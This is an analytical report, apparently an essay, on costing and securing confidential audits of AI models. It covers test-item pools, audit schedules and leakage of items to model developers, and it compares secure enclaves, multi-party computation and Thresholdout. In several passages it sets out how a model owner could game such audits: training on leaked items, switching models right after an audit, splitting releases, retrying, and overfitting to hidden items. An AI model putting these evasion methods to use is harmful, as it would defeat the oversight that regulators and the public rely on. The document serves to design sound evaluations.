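Epoch AI published its large correction to FrontierMath 19 months after announcing the benchmark, and Zhai and colleagues published theirs to Humanity's Last Exam about a year after its release. By then, many models had attempted the items in both benchmarks. Each new attempt is a chance to notice a faulty item, especially when several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the key.

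Items retired after one audit never get this benefit, because nobody has tested their replacements at length. Correcting an old item can still change the result of a past audit, but it does not improve the next set of items. NAEP typically uses an item in four administrations, so it can spread the cost of its checks over all of them, while the auditor has to pay for the same quality in every audit.

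The insurer receives the keys along with the items, so it could point out wrong keys after the audit. But it has an obvious reason to report only the errors that lowered the score, and if the auditor corrected only those, the score could only rise. A fair appeal would also require the auditor to check the keys for items on which the model got credit, which means paying for more expert time after the audit. Settling the keys before the audit is simpler and leaves less room for argument.

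### Trying out items without exposing them

Trying out new items on modern language models is a cheap way to catch faulty ones early. But many of the strongest models are available only as hosted models, which run on their developer's servers, so testing an item on one sends its text to the developer. The developer can store the question, have its own experts work out the answer, and train a later model on both.

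If that company is the one under audit, a trial shows it the items before it commits to a model, so they are unsafe even for the first audit. The company does not have the answer keys yet, but this is weak protection for questions that experts can solve. The risk is smaller if the audited model belongs to an insurer and the hosted model to an unrelated company, unless the insurer built its claims model on that company's technology.

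Item writers can accidentally cause the same exposure. METR told its contributors to turn off chat history if they used ChatGPT, and to avoid other AI assistants unless they were sure the provider would not train on their data. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss them only over the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email. Yet their reward depended on whether o4-mini failed to solve the problem, so someone had to send the problem to OpenAI's model.

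The same thing happens with finished items. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports on tests of GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, through both its web app and its programming interface. The model solved some problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI. Those results show no sign that OpenAI misused the text. But an auditor cannot verify from outside what a company does with the questions it receives, so a contract that forbids training on them relies on the company's word.

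The auditor can instead download models whose weights are public and run them on its own computers. These models may be weaker than the audited model, and so less useful for finding errors in very hard items, but they can still show whether a question is confusingly worded or whether the scoring program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. The auditor could also hire human test-takers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered participants $150 each for four and a half hours of work, plus a shared prize pool of $10,000. With 40 participants, that would come to $16,000 before the cost of organising the event. Each participant could also leak the items.

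## How quickly does a pool run out, and how does audit frequency trade against its size?

If an auditor retires every item after one audit, the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam are enough for three small audits, and FrontierMath is too small for even one. With a fixed supply of new items, the auditor must choose between a few large audits and many small ones. Small monthly audits catch a collapse in quality within weeks but can miss a slight decline for years. A small monthly screening, followed by a full audit only when the result looks bad, mostly avoids this problem. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but those audits check compliance and internal controls, and the law does not require them to use new test items.

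### The pool equation

An auditor who plans several years ahead can work out the size of the pool from

items needed = (items per audit × audits per year × models × years) ÷ uses per item

Suppose a regulator audits ten insurers, each with one claims model, every quarter for five years. If each audit uses 1,600 items and each item is used only once, the regulator needs 1,600 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 320,000 items. At the earlier estimate of $206 per usable claims item, the pool costs about $66 million. Using each item twice would halve that cost, if there were a safe way to reuse items.

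No existing collection of expert-written questions comes near this size. The table shows how many complete audits each collection could supply if every item is used only once. The 738-item audit is the loose one, with a 5-point margin and a 5% risk.

| Collection | Items | Audits of 738 | Audits of 1,600 | Audits of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, without questions marked uncertain in *HLE-Verified* | 1,811 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
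| The same, only questions that passed unchanged | 668 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FrontierMath | 338 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even these figures overstate the supply, because Humanity's Last Exam is public and none of its questions can be used in a secure audit. A secret pool of the same size would run out at the fourth quarterly audit, nine months after the first. It would also be hard to replace, since nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the original, according to Epoch AI.

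An auditor who used all 338 FrontierMath problems at once would have a margin of 7.4 points at a 5% risk, so a pass would guarantee only that the true error rate is within about 15 points of the allowed rate. The auditor would also have to leave out the 12 problems that Epoch AI has made public and, when auditing an OpenAI model, the subset to which OpenAI has exclusive access as the benchmark's funder.

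The total cost also rises in proportion to the number of audits. A 10,000-item audit costs $2 million at $200 per item and $10 million at $1,000 per item. Four a year would cost $8 million or $40 million, respectively.

An auditor needs 15,000 drafts a year to get 12,000 usable insurance claims items if 80% survive. If each draft takes two hours of specialists' time to write and check, that is 30,000 hours, or about 18 people working full time. This is feasible for insurance claims but not for research mathematics.

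Buying five years' supply in advance would not help much. Insurers change their policies and customers file new kinds of claims, so items written today will slowly stop resembling the claims the model decides. The larger the stock, the more is also lost if someone leaks it.

### Dividing a fixed supply into more audits

Suppose the auditor can get 12,000 new items a year for one insurer and accepts a 0.1% risk of error in each audit. The insurer's model may have a true error rate of up to 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the supply can buy any of these schedules:

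| Audits per year | Items per audit | Guarantee gap (2δ) | Highest true error rate a pass allows | Average time before an audit catches a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 3.6 points | 8.6% | 6 months |
| 4 | 3,000 | 7.1 points | 12.1% | About 6 weeks |
| 12 | 1,000 | 12.3 points | 17.3% | About 2 weeks |

The guarantee gap is the difference between the error rate the rule allows and the highest rate that could plausibly pass the audit. A change here means the insurer has started using a retrained model, or customers have started filing claims the old model handles badly. If changes come at random times, the average wait from a change to the next audit is half the interval between audits.

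With a fixed yearly supply of items, running four times as many audits cuts the wait between them to a quarter but doubles the gap. Monthly audits would need 144,000 items a year to keep the yearly audit's 3.6-point gap. At $206 per item, that would cost about $30 million a year, compared with $2.5 million for a yearly audit.

The figures in the last column also hold only if the next audit catches the change. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a 1,000-item audit allows a measured error rate of up to about 11.2%. A model whose error rate has risen from 5% to 8% has less than one chance in a thousand of failing such an audit, so the insurer could pass every month for years.

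Most of this weakness comes from using Hoeffding's inequality. Setting the limits from the binomial distribution, with the same 0.1% risk of failing a model whose true error rate is 5%, gives limits of 675 errors in 12,000 items, 188 in 3,000 and 73 in 1,000. A pass then rules out true error rates above about 6.3%, 7.8% and 10.2%, respectively. The next table shows how many months the insurer takes, on average, to fail an audit under these limits if its model's error rate jumps from 5% to a higher level and stays there.

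| Error rate after the change | 1 audit a year | 4 audits a year | 12 audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8% | 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 6% | 6.5 | 10 | 25 |

Monthly audits are now much better at catching the 8% model, and they still catch the 20% model twelve times sooner than a yearly audit. But they take about two years to catch a one-point decline, which a yearly audit usually catches the first time.

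Suppose the insurer decides 10,000 claims a month. If the error rate jumps to 20%, customers suffer about 9,000 extra wrong decisions before a yearly audit catches it, and about 750 before a monthly one does. If the rate rises to only 6%, they suffer about 650 with yearly audits and 2,500 with monthly ones. Monthly audits therefore prevent about 8,250 wrong decisions in the first case but allow about 1,850 more in the second. An auditor who expects large, sudden failures should prefer frequent audits, and one who has to enforce a strict limit should prefer larger, less frequent ones.

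These averages assume that the insurer doesn't choose when the change happens. A dishonest insurer could switch to a worse model the day after an audit and have the whole interval before the next one, which doubles the average wait. Random dates would keep the insurer from knowing when the next audit will come, but they would not shorten the expected wait. If audits come at completely random moments, on average once a year, the expected wait is a full year whenever the change happens.

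### False alarms add up

Frequent audits also give an honest insurer more chances to fail through bad luck. If each audit has a 5% chance of failing a model that should pass, the chance of at least one such false alarm in k independent audits is

1 − 0.95^k

The chance that a borderline but acceptable insurer fails at least one audit in a year is about 19% with four audits, 46% with twelve and 93% with weekly audits. A regulator that audited monthly and suspended insurers after any failure would suspend nearly half of these insurers every year.

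The simplest correction is to divide the yearly risk equally among the audits. A total of 5% over twelve audits leaves about 0.42% for each. With a 5-point margin, Hoeffding's inequality then requires 1,235 items per audit instead of 738. Twelve audits need 14,820 items instead of 8,856, so a supply of 12,000 a year is no longer enough.

The 46% applies to a model exactly at the allowed error rate, and a slightly better model is much less likely to fail. With 1,000 items and a limit of 61 errors, a model with a 5% error rate fails an audit about 5% of the time. A model with a 4% error rate has less than a 1% chance of even one false alarm in twelve audits. An insurer can therefore avoid most of the risk by keeping its model's error rate a little below the allowed rate.

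A bad model can also pass by chance if its owner can keep retrying. A model that should fail but has a 5% chance of passing each time will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. The auditor needs to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure. Either is cheaper than letting the insurer use up batches of items until its model passes by chance.

### Fixed dates or new releases

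With a calendar schedule, the auditor knows a year in advance how many items to order. But an insurer that retrains its model in February and has its audit in December must either keep the new model out of use for ten months or run it without a certificate.

Auditing every release before it goes into use closes this gap, but the owner's release schedule then determines how many items the auditor needs. An insurer that retrains every month would use 19,200 items a year in full audits of 1,600 items each. Charging the insurer for each audit gives it a reason to combine small updates into larger ones, but also to postpone useful corrections, which is harmful if the current model is wrongly denying claims.

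Release audits also need a definition of a release, since even a tiny update means the model no longer matches the published commitment. Auditing only substantial changes would save items, but an insurer could then avoid audits by splitting a large change into small ones. Comparing each new model with the last audited version, rather than the previous version, would prevent this.

Even auditing every release misses some failures. An insurer can leave its model unchanged for three years while a new medical treatment or a new type of fraud makes the model's decisions less accurate. Without a release, nothing triggers an audit, so an auditor who relies on releases also needs occasional audits scheduled by date.

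### Screening first, then a full audit

A two-stage schedule uses a small audit to decide when a large one is worth its cost. For the insurer, it could work as follows.

1. Once a year, the auditor runs a full audit with 1,600 new items. The model passes if it makes no more than 108 errors.
2. In each of the other eleven months, the insurer commits to its current model and the auditor screens it with 300 new items.
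3. If the model makes 20 errors or fewer, the auditor takes no further action that month.
4. If it makes 21 or more, the auditor runs another full audit on the same committed model, with 1,600 items that were not part of the screening.

A model whose error rate has risen to 9% has a 91% chance of triggering a full audit at the first screening and a 99% chance within two screenings. The trigger comes an average of about 18 days after the change. The full audit then almost certainly fails the model.

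A model with an acceptable 5% error rate triggers a full audit in about 7.8% of screenings. Over eleven monthly screenings, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 59%. This is tolerable because the model almost always passes the full audit, so a false trigger uses up test items but rarely causes the insurer to lose its certificate. For a model with a 4% error rate, false triggers fall to about 1% of screenings.

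The yearly number of items compares well with the alternatives:

| Schedule for one insurer | Items per year | Cost at $206 per item |
|---|---|---|
| One full audit | 1,600 | $330,000 |
| Four full audits | 6,400 | $1.3 million |
| Twelve full audits | 19,200 | $4.0 million |
| Two-stage, model with 4% errors | About 5,100 on average | $1.0 million |
| Two-stage, model with 5% errors | About 6,300 on average | $1.3 million |

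The auditor gets a check every month for about the price of quarterly audits. But demand varies from year to year, and the auditor must have the extra items ready before a full audit is triggered. The scheduled audits use 4,900 items. A reserve of 4,800 more, enough for three triggered audits, would cover about 99% of years for a 5% model. The total of 9,700 fits within a supply of 12,000, and any unused items stay in the pool.

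The full audit must not reuse the screening items or count their results. A model gets a full audit only if it made unusually many errors on those 300 items, so counting them would make an honest model look worse than it is. The insurer must also be unable to replace the model between the two stages. If it withdraws a model after a bad screening and submits a better one, the auditor should treat the better one as a new release and start again.

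A model with a 9% error rate passes one screening in eleven, so passing doesn't guarantee that a model performs acceptably. Screening is even worse at detecting small declines, so the auditor still needs the yearly audit to find them. That audit is less precise with 1,600 items than with 12,000.

### What the law requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models. The rule covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The yearly audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York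 have similar safety laws but do not require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both treat this as the most significant difference.

Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* do not have to use up test items. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the law, for example by publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor might decide to test a model to check the developer's claims, but the law does not require this, let alone with items the developer has never seen.

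Under the audit rules, a developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can forbid copying and note-taking, but the rules provide no way to keep the auditor's test items from the developer. That omission is understandable in a compliance audit, but a regulator who wanted to measure models under this law would have to add that protection.

The law sets the timing of two other duties, neither of which requires new test items. A large developer must publish summaries of its own risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators were involved, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer's own plan must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial, so the series of small changes described above could avoid this duty. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models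 internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

European rules come closer to a two-stage schedule. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. Regulators will presume that providers who follow a voluntary code of practice meet the Act's requirements, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, treats evaluations as integral to a model's whole lifecycle. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and another before the provider updates its report on the model.

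This resembles the insurer's screenings and full audits, but the purpose is different. The Act requires the provider to do the evaluation, and a provider that tests its own model with its own items has normally seen them before. Repeating the evaluation, however often, cannot give the guarantee that Luck and colleagues get from items drawn after the owner has committed to a model.

### What developers have promised

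Evaluation schedules can be hard to keep even without a shortage of items. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once required itself to evaluate them every three months. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one 2024 round three days late because its teams were still improving their methods for bringing out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The limit was skilled staff time, so an auditor with plenty of items could still have to choose between frequent tests and good ones.

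Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and separately analyses any model it deploys that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. Limiting separate analyses to these models saves effort on minor releases. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model is significantly more capable, whereas the trigger in the two-stage audit above is a count of errors that the insurer cannot influence after it has committed.

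Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's risk reports are not timed to model releases, though he noted that they supplement other sources. One of these is the system card, which Anthropic publishes with every release to describe the model's abilities and risks. After reading the August 2026 report, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that his early scepticism had been wrong and that the reports reveal much new information.

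Auditing every release would use many more items per year than auditing with every Risk Report. Anthropic wrote separate system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so even a small version change can count as a new release. At 1,600 items per audit, a developer with six such releases a year would need 9,600 items, compared with 3,200 to 6,400 for an audit with every Risk Report and 1,600 for one yearly audit.

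Anthropic's commitments to outside scrutiny do not create this demand either. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's procedures, and it specifies that this review does not cover substantive outcomes. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if a trust that helps govern the company asks for a review. These experts comment on Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, but the policy does not require them to run their own tests.

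The table sets these rules beside the protocol that does need new items.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | New test items required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois independent audit | Yearly from 2028 | Outside check of compliance and internal controls | No |
| Illinois transparency report | New or substantially modified model | Developer's summary of its own assessments | No |
| Illinois report on internal use | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Developer's summary of its own assessments | No |
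| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Anthropic's own evidence and analysis | No |
| Anthropic's procedural review | About once a year | Outside check of procedures | No |
| Commit-sample-prove | Every audit | Proof of the error rate on newly drawn items | Yes |

The large developers could afford more than the law requires. A 10,000-item audit at $1,000 per item would cost $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for the Illinois audit rule. Finding enough qualified writers would probably be harder than paying for the audit.

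However, if Illinois added a confidential test of this size and made the developer pay for the items, it would have to raise its penalties, because skipping the audit would otherwise cost less than having it. According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that fails to have the required audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

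## Can any item be used more than once?

An auditor can safely use an item in several audits if every owner commits to its model before any of them sees the item, or if the item stays hidden from the owners throughout. If the auditor mixes old items with new ones, as school tests do, an owner that has seen the old ones can still inflate its score. Hiding items costs far less than replacing them, but the cheapest way to hide them requires the auditor and the owners to trust the companies that make and run the hardware.

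### What known items do to a score

Suppose an owner knows a share r of the items, and its model answers all of those correctly. If the model's true accuracy is p, it will score

score = p + r(1 − p)

If a model's owner knows a quarter of the items, the test misses a quarter of the model's errors. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 85%.

A model passes the insurer's 1,600-item audit if it makes at most 108 errors. This table shows how often a model with a true error rate of 9% would pass, even though it should fail.

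| Share of items the insurer knows | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| None | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 19% | 22% |
| 25% | 53% |

The auditor could correct the score if it knew r, but only the insurer knows how much of the old material it trained on. The share should also include items that resemble known ones. If an auditor writes five questions about each claim file, an insurer that has seen one question knows the file behind the other four. This is why Luck and colleagues warn against reusing test data that the owner has learned.

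### One set of items for several owners

The regulator in the earlier example needed 320,000 items to audit ten insurers every quarter for five years, at a cost of about $66 million. If all ten insurers received the same 1,600 items each quarter, the regulator would need 32,000 items, at a cost of about $6.6 million.

Using the same items for all ten insurers is safe if they all commit to their models before the regulator releases any items. They can then discuss the items freely, because none of them can change its model. But if one insurer is audited in March and another in April, the first can pass the items to the second. The saving therefore depends on a common deadline, which is awkward for insurers that retrain at different times.

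*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a similar sealed exam for language models, in which teams freeze their submissions before the test. Only a small committee bound by conflict-of-interest rules can access the tasks. The organisers also publish a hash of the encrypted task archive, so anyone can later check that nobody altered the tasks after the evaluation. In the insurers' case, this would stop a regulator from quietly changing the items to help one of them.

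A mistake does more damage when audits share a set. If someone on the regulator's staff leaks the items before the deadline, all ten audits are compromised. Sharing also works only if the insurers handle similar claims, because a set drawn from car accidents is of little use for testing a model that decides health claims.

If the regulator cannot arrange a common date, it could reuse a batch with an insurer that has not seen it. Competitors have little reason to help each other pass, but items could still leak if they hire each other's staff or buy software from the same supplier. If each insurer has a 5% chance of leaking the batch, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the first nine has leaked it by the time the tenth receives it. A leak would probably expose the whole batch, so the known share, r, could jump from zero to 100%.

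Test items can leak by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that tested OpenAI's models. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have given OpenAI their test data, because they used the models through services that did not rule out training on it. The survey counted about 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks. An insurer that tries old audit items on a hosted model could expose them in the same way.

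### Replacing a quarter of the items each time

School tests routinely reuse items. According to the National Academies, a NAEP assessment has about 200 items and typically uses each in four administrations, so it needs only about 50 new ones each time. At $7,400 per surviving item, before trial costs, those 50 cost $370,000, while replacing all 200 would cost about $1.5 million.

NAEP can reuse items because it tests a new sample of pupils each time, and each pupil sees only some of the items, takes no copy home and gains nothing from a high score. In an audit, the same insurer is tested each time, sees every item, can keep copies and benefits from a high score. If the auditor replaced only a quarter of the items, the insurer would already know the other 75% at the second audit. A model that decides 20% of new claims wrongly but gets the known items right would then have a measured error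 rate of 5% and pass easily.

Testing programmes also reuse some old items to make results comparable. These anchor items appear in several tests and show whether a score rose because the test-takers improved or because the new items were easier. Suppose the insurer's March model gets 90% of the anchors and 88% of the other items right, while its June model gets 92% of the same anchors and 93% of a new set. The score rose 2 points on the anchors and 5 on the other items, so the new set must be about 3 points easier. On the March scale, the June model's score on the new items is 90%.

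If the insurer has seen the anchors, this calculation can inflate its score even on items it has never seen. Suppose the June model is no better than the March one and the new items are just as hard as the old ones, but the insurer has trained the June model on the anchors. The score on the anchors rises from 90% to 95%, while the score on the other items stays at 88%. If the 5-point rise is taken as a real improvement, the new items appear to be 5 points harder than the old ones, so the calculation raises the score on them from 88% to 93%.

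Testing programmes look for anchors that have become easier than the rest and drop them. This catches a few leaked items, but if the insurer has trained its model on all the anchors, none stands out.

An accuracy audit based on large random samples of claims does not need anchor items, because the samples will be about equally hard. Sets of expert-written tasks may need some link, but instead of repeating items, the auditor could download several public models and run each on both sets. The models' weights stay fixed, so running them on the first set does not affect their scores on the second, and a difference in scores shows which set is harder. This works less well if the items that are hard for the audited model are not the ones that are hard for the public models.

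### Limiting how often an item appears

Many computerised tests for people also protect items by capping the share of test-takers who see each one. Without a cap, an adaptive test that always chose the most informative item would give almost everyone the same few items. In the Sympson–Hetter method, which dates from the 1980s, the computer selects the best item and then decides at random whether to use it. If the item is rejected, the computer tries the next best. The programme uses simulations to set the probability of using each item once it is selected, so that no item reaches more than, say, 20% of test-takers.

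An auditor could copy this by keeping a pool of 16,000 items and drawing 1,600 at random for each audit, so that each item appears in a tenth of the audits on average. But the insurer would already know roughly 10% of the items in its second audit, 19% in its third and 27% in its fourth. For a model with a 9% error rate, the chance of passing would rise from under 0.1% in the first audit to 2.4% in the second, 22% in the third and more than half in the fourth.

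Exposure limits work when thousands of people each see a small part of the pool and few of them share what they remember. An insurer keeps every item from every audit, so after ten audits it would have about 65% of the pool.

### Can a comparison reveal cheating?

The auditor might keep using old items but include some new ones as a check. If the model does much better on the old items, the owner has probably trained on them. OpenAI, for example, funded the FrontierMath benchmark and can see much of it. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it originally commissioned. According to an Epoch AI statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal.

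Tier 4 had 48 private problems when Epoch AI ran the tests below. OpenAI had access to 28 of these problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. The results come from two Epoch AI publications, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
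|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI found no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro was overfitted to the problems OpenAI could see. This is fair, since training on the solutions should have made the model do better on those problems, not worse. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that five of the eight problems the model solved were held out.

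But these results cannot rule out that OpenAI's access made a difference. With so few Tier 4 problems, chance alone can produce a gap of about 28 points in either direction. The held-out problems may also be easier, which could hide a real advantage on the other 28. The June 2026 revision has since corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so some of these results come from faulty problems, and the 28/20 split is out of date.

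The larger set, Tiers 1–3, is also inconclusive. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of its 290 problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on those than on the other 53. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant, but by the formula for known items, training on about 17% of the 237 would be enough to produce it. OpenAI also had the text of all 290 problems, so the comparison cannot detect an advantage from knowing the questions alone.

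Much better results on old, exposed items than on new ones would be a warning sign, but a small difference is weak evidence of honesty. The check is also poor value for the insurer's audit. Suppose the insurer's true error rate is 9% and it knows a quarter of the old items. The auditor would need about 2,200 old items and 2,200 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An audit that used only new items would need 1,600.

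### Hiding the items from the owner

All these problems disappear if the owner never sees the items. Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research built TRUCE, a system that supports five ways of running a private test. They timed three of these on Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Arrangement | What the two sides must trust | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| The owner runs the model on the items | The owner not to train on them | Not timed |
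| The auditor runs a model with public weights | The auditor to run the test correctly | Not timed |
| A third party receives the model and the items | The third party to keep both secret | 0.053 |
| Secure hardware receives both | The hardware and the software on it | 0.054 |
| Multi-party computation | The cryptography, and both sides to follow the protocol | 12.3 |

In multi-party computation, the owner's and the auditor's computers exchange scrambled messages and jointly calculate the result without either side learning the other's data. For Llama2-7B, this took about 230 times as long as an ordinary run and generated 199,000 gigabytes of traffic for 5,153 items. A 1,600-item audit would take about five and a half hours and generate 62,000 gigabytes. That would probably still cost much less than buying 1,600 new items for $330,000. The insurer's claims model may also be far smaller than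 Llama2-7B. With BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model, the same audit would take about 35 minutes.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is more pessimistic. It says homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data while it stays encrypted, is several orders of magnitude too slow for models of this kind, and it expects similar difficulties with multi-party computation. Rajore and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is overstated for small models and short items, though it is plausible for the largest models. A more immediate problem is that the fastest protocols assume both sides follow the rules, which an auditor cannot assume of an insurer with a motive to cheat. Stricter protocols exist, but the 12.3 seconds does not include the extra time they take.

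Secure hardware is much faster. An audit could run in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the company running the machine cannot read it.

1. The insurer or the auditor starts an enclave on a cloud provider's machine.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The insurer sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted items and answer keys.
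4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result.
5. The enclave shuts down and destroys its encryption keys.

In Rajore and colleagues' tests on graphics chips, secure mode increased running time by 1% to 18%, with the largest increase for BERT-Base. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had to use ordinary processors because their Amazon cloud enclaves did not support graphics chips. Their system cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At 500 tokens per item, a 1,600-item audit would cost about $46 and take five days.

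The cost is negligible, but the enclave's limited memory is a more serious problem because it forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress their model, a version of Llama 3.1. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed model, run on a graphics chip, scored 58.9%. The researchers attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the two setups could process. An audit with a 2-point margin cannot certify a model by testing a version that scores 7.5 points lower.

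*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of this kind to protect both a company's proprietary model and another organisation's secret items. The researchers ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, using items from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. AVERI, an independent institute that evaluates AI systems, decrypted and judged the answers. The researchers' figure for the extra computing, less than 5%, comes from Nvidia rather than their own measurements. The main costs they report are legal agreements and the staff time needed to review code.

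Both sides have to review the code because the insurer's software could copy the items and send them out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts use only approved functions that cannot transmit data. Google's model relied on proprietary functions that were too difficult to replace, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had inspected.

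Enclaves also protect the items only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against the auditor. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the enclave's report, so an auditor worried about Google as the model owner still had to trust it as the cloud provider. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes dedicated devices that would reveal only the final result to each side, but an auditor would have to trust those devices too.

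Reuse makes a security failure more damaging. If an enclave leaks a pool of items that the auditor planned to use for five years, every later audit is at risk, and the auditor may not find out. The auditor loses nothing if single-use items leak after the owner has committed, because it was going to retire them anyway. The insurer also cannot challenge wrong answer keys that it never sees, so someone independent should check them.

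### When only the results come out

Even hidden items become less useful with repeated use, because each result reveals a little about them. An insurer could submit 100 versions of its model and keep the one with the best score. If every version had a true error rate of 7% and the results varied independently, the best would have a measured error rate of about 5.4% on 1,600 items by luck alone. The insurer could also change how its model treats one type of claim, see whether the score improves, and repeat this until the model fits the hidden items.

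Cynthia Dwork and colleagues address this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their method, Thresholdout, uses two sets of data: a training set that the researcher can see, and a holdout set that only the program can see. When the researcher asks how well a model does, the program

1. calculates the model's score on both sets;
2. checks whether the two scores differ by more than a small threshold, to which it adds random noise;
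3. if they do not, returns the score on the training set, which the researcher could have calculated anyway;
4. if they do, returns the holdout score with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.

When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. Most answers reveal only that the two scores are close, so the researcher learns very little about the holdout set. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of that size.

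This is useful for researchers who ask thousands of questions, but less so for an auditor who asks twenty. With a 2-point margin, a 0.1% risk and noise of about half a point, the paper's formula requires about 22,000 hidden items for a budget of one overfitted model and 200,000 for a budget of ten. By Hoeffding's inequality, ten audits with new items would need 95,000 in total. The paper's figures are worst-case guarantees. A smaller set might do well in practice, but an auditor could not prove that it would.

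A simpler result in the same paper suits audits better. If the owner learns only whether it passed each audit, 20 audits have about a million possible sequences of results. The owner can plan a different model for each sequence, but no more than that, because the results are all it learns about the items. The auditor therefore needs enough items to keep the total risk across all these models low. To keep it at one in a thousand, the risk for each model must be about one in a billion, which takes about 6,000 items by the binomial calculation behind the 1,600-item audit.

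One hidden set of 6,000 items, costing $1.2 million, could thus replace the 32,000 new items that one insurer would need for quarterly audits over five years. Even if the regulator's ten insurers shared every result with each other, about 45,000 hidden items would be enough for all of them, compared with 320,000 new ones. The auditor would still have to replace some items as the insurers' claims change.

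The saving depends on the auditor revealing only whether the model passed or failed. If the auditor announced the exact number of errors each time, the same guarantee for one insurer would require about 68,000 items, more than twice the total in 20 new batches. Telling the insurer which kinds of claims its model got wrong would also use up part of the protection, although an honest insurer needs that information to improve its model.

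None of this helps if the owner sees the items, as it does in the commit-sample-prove protocol. The text of 6,000 claims gives the insurer everything it needs to build a model that answers all of them correctly, whereas a pass or fail result reveals at most one bit. Adding noise to the score makes no difference, because the insurer can learn about the items without the score.

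## Are generated items cheaper, and do they measure the same thing?

A generated item is written by a program or an AI model, sometimes for less than a cent. But if specialists still check every answer key, a generated insurance claim costs about half as much as one written by a specialist, and nearly all of that cost is the checking. In several studies, generated tests ranked AI models in nearly the same order as human-written tests, but the scores agreed much less well, in one case differing by about 21 points. A threshold that suits one kind of item can therefore give wrong results with the other.

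### Filling in a template

The oldest method uses a template, an item with slots that a program fills in. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) explains it with a question about hernias from a medical licensing exam.

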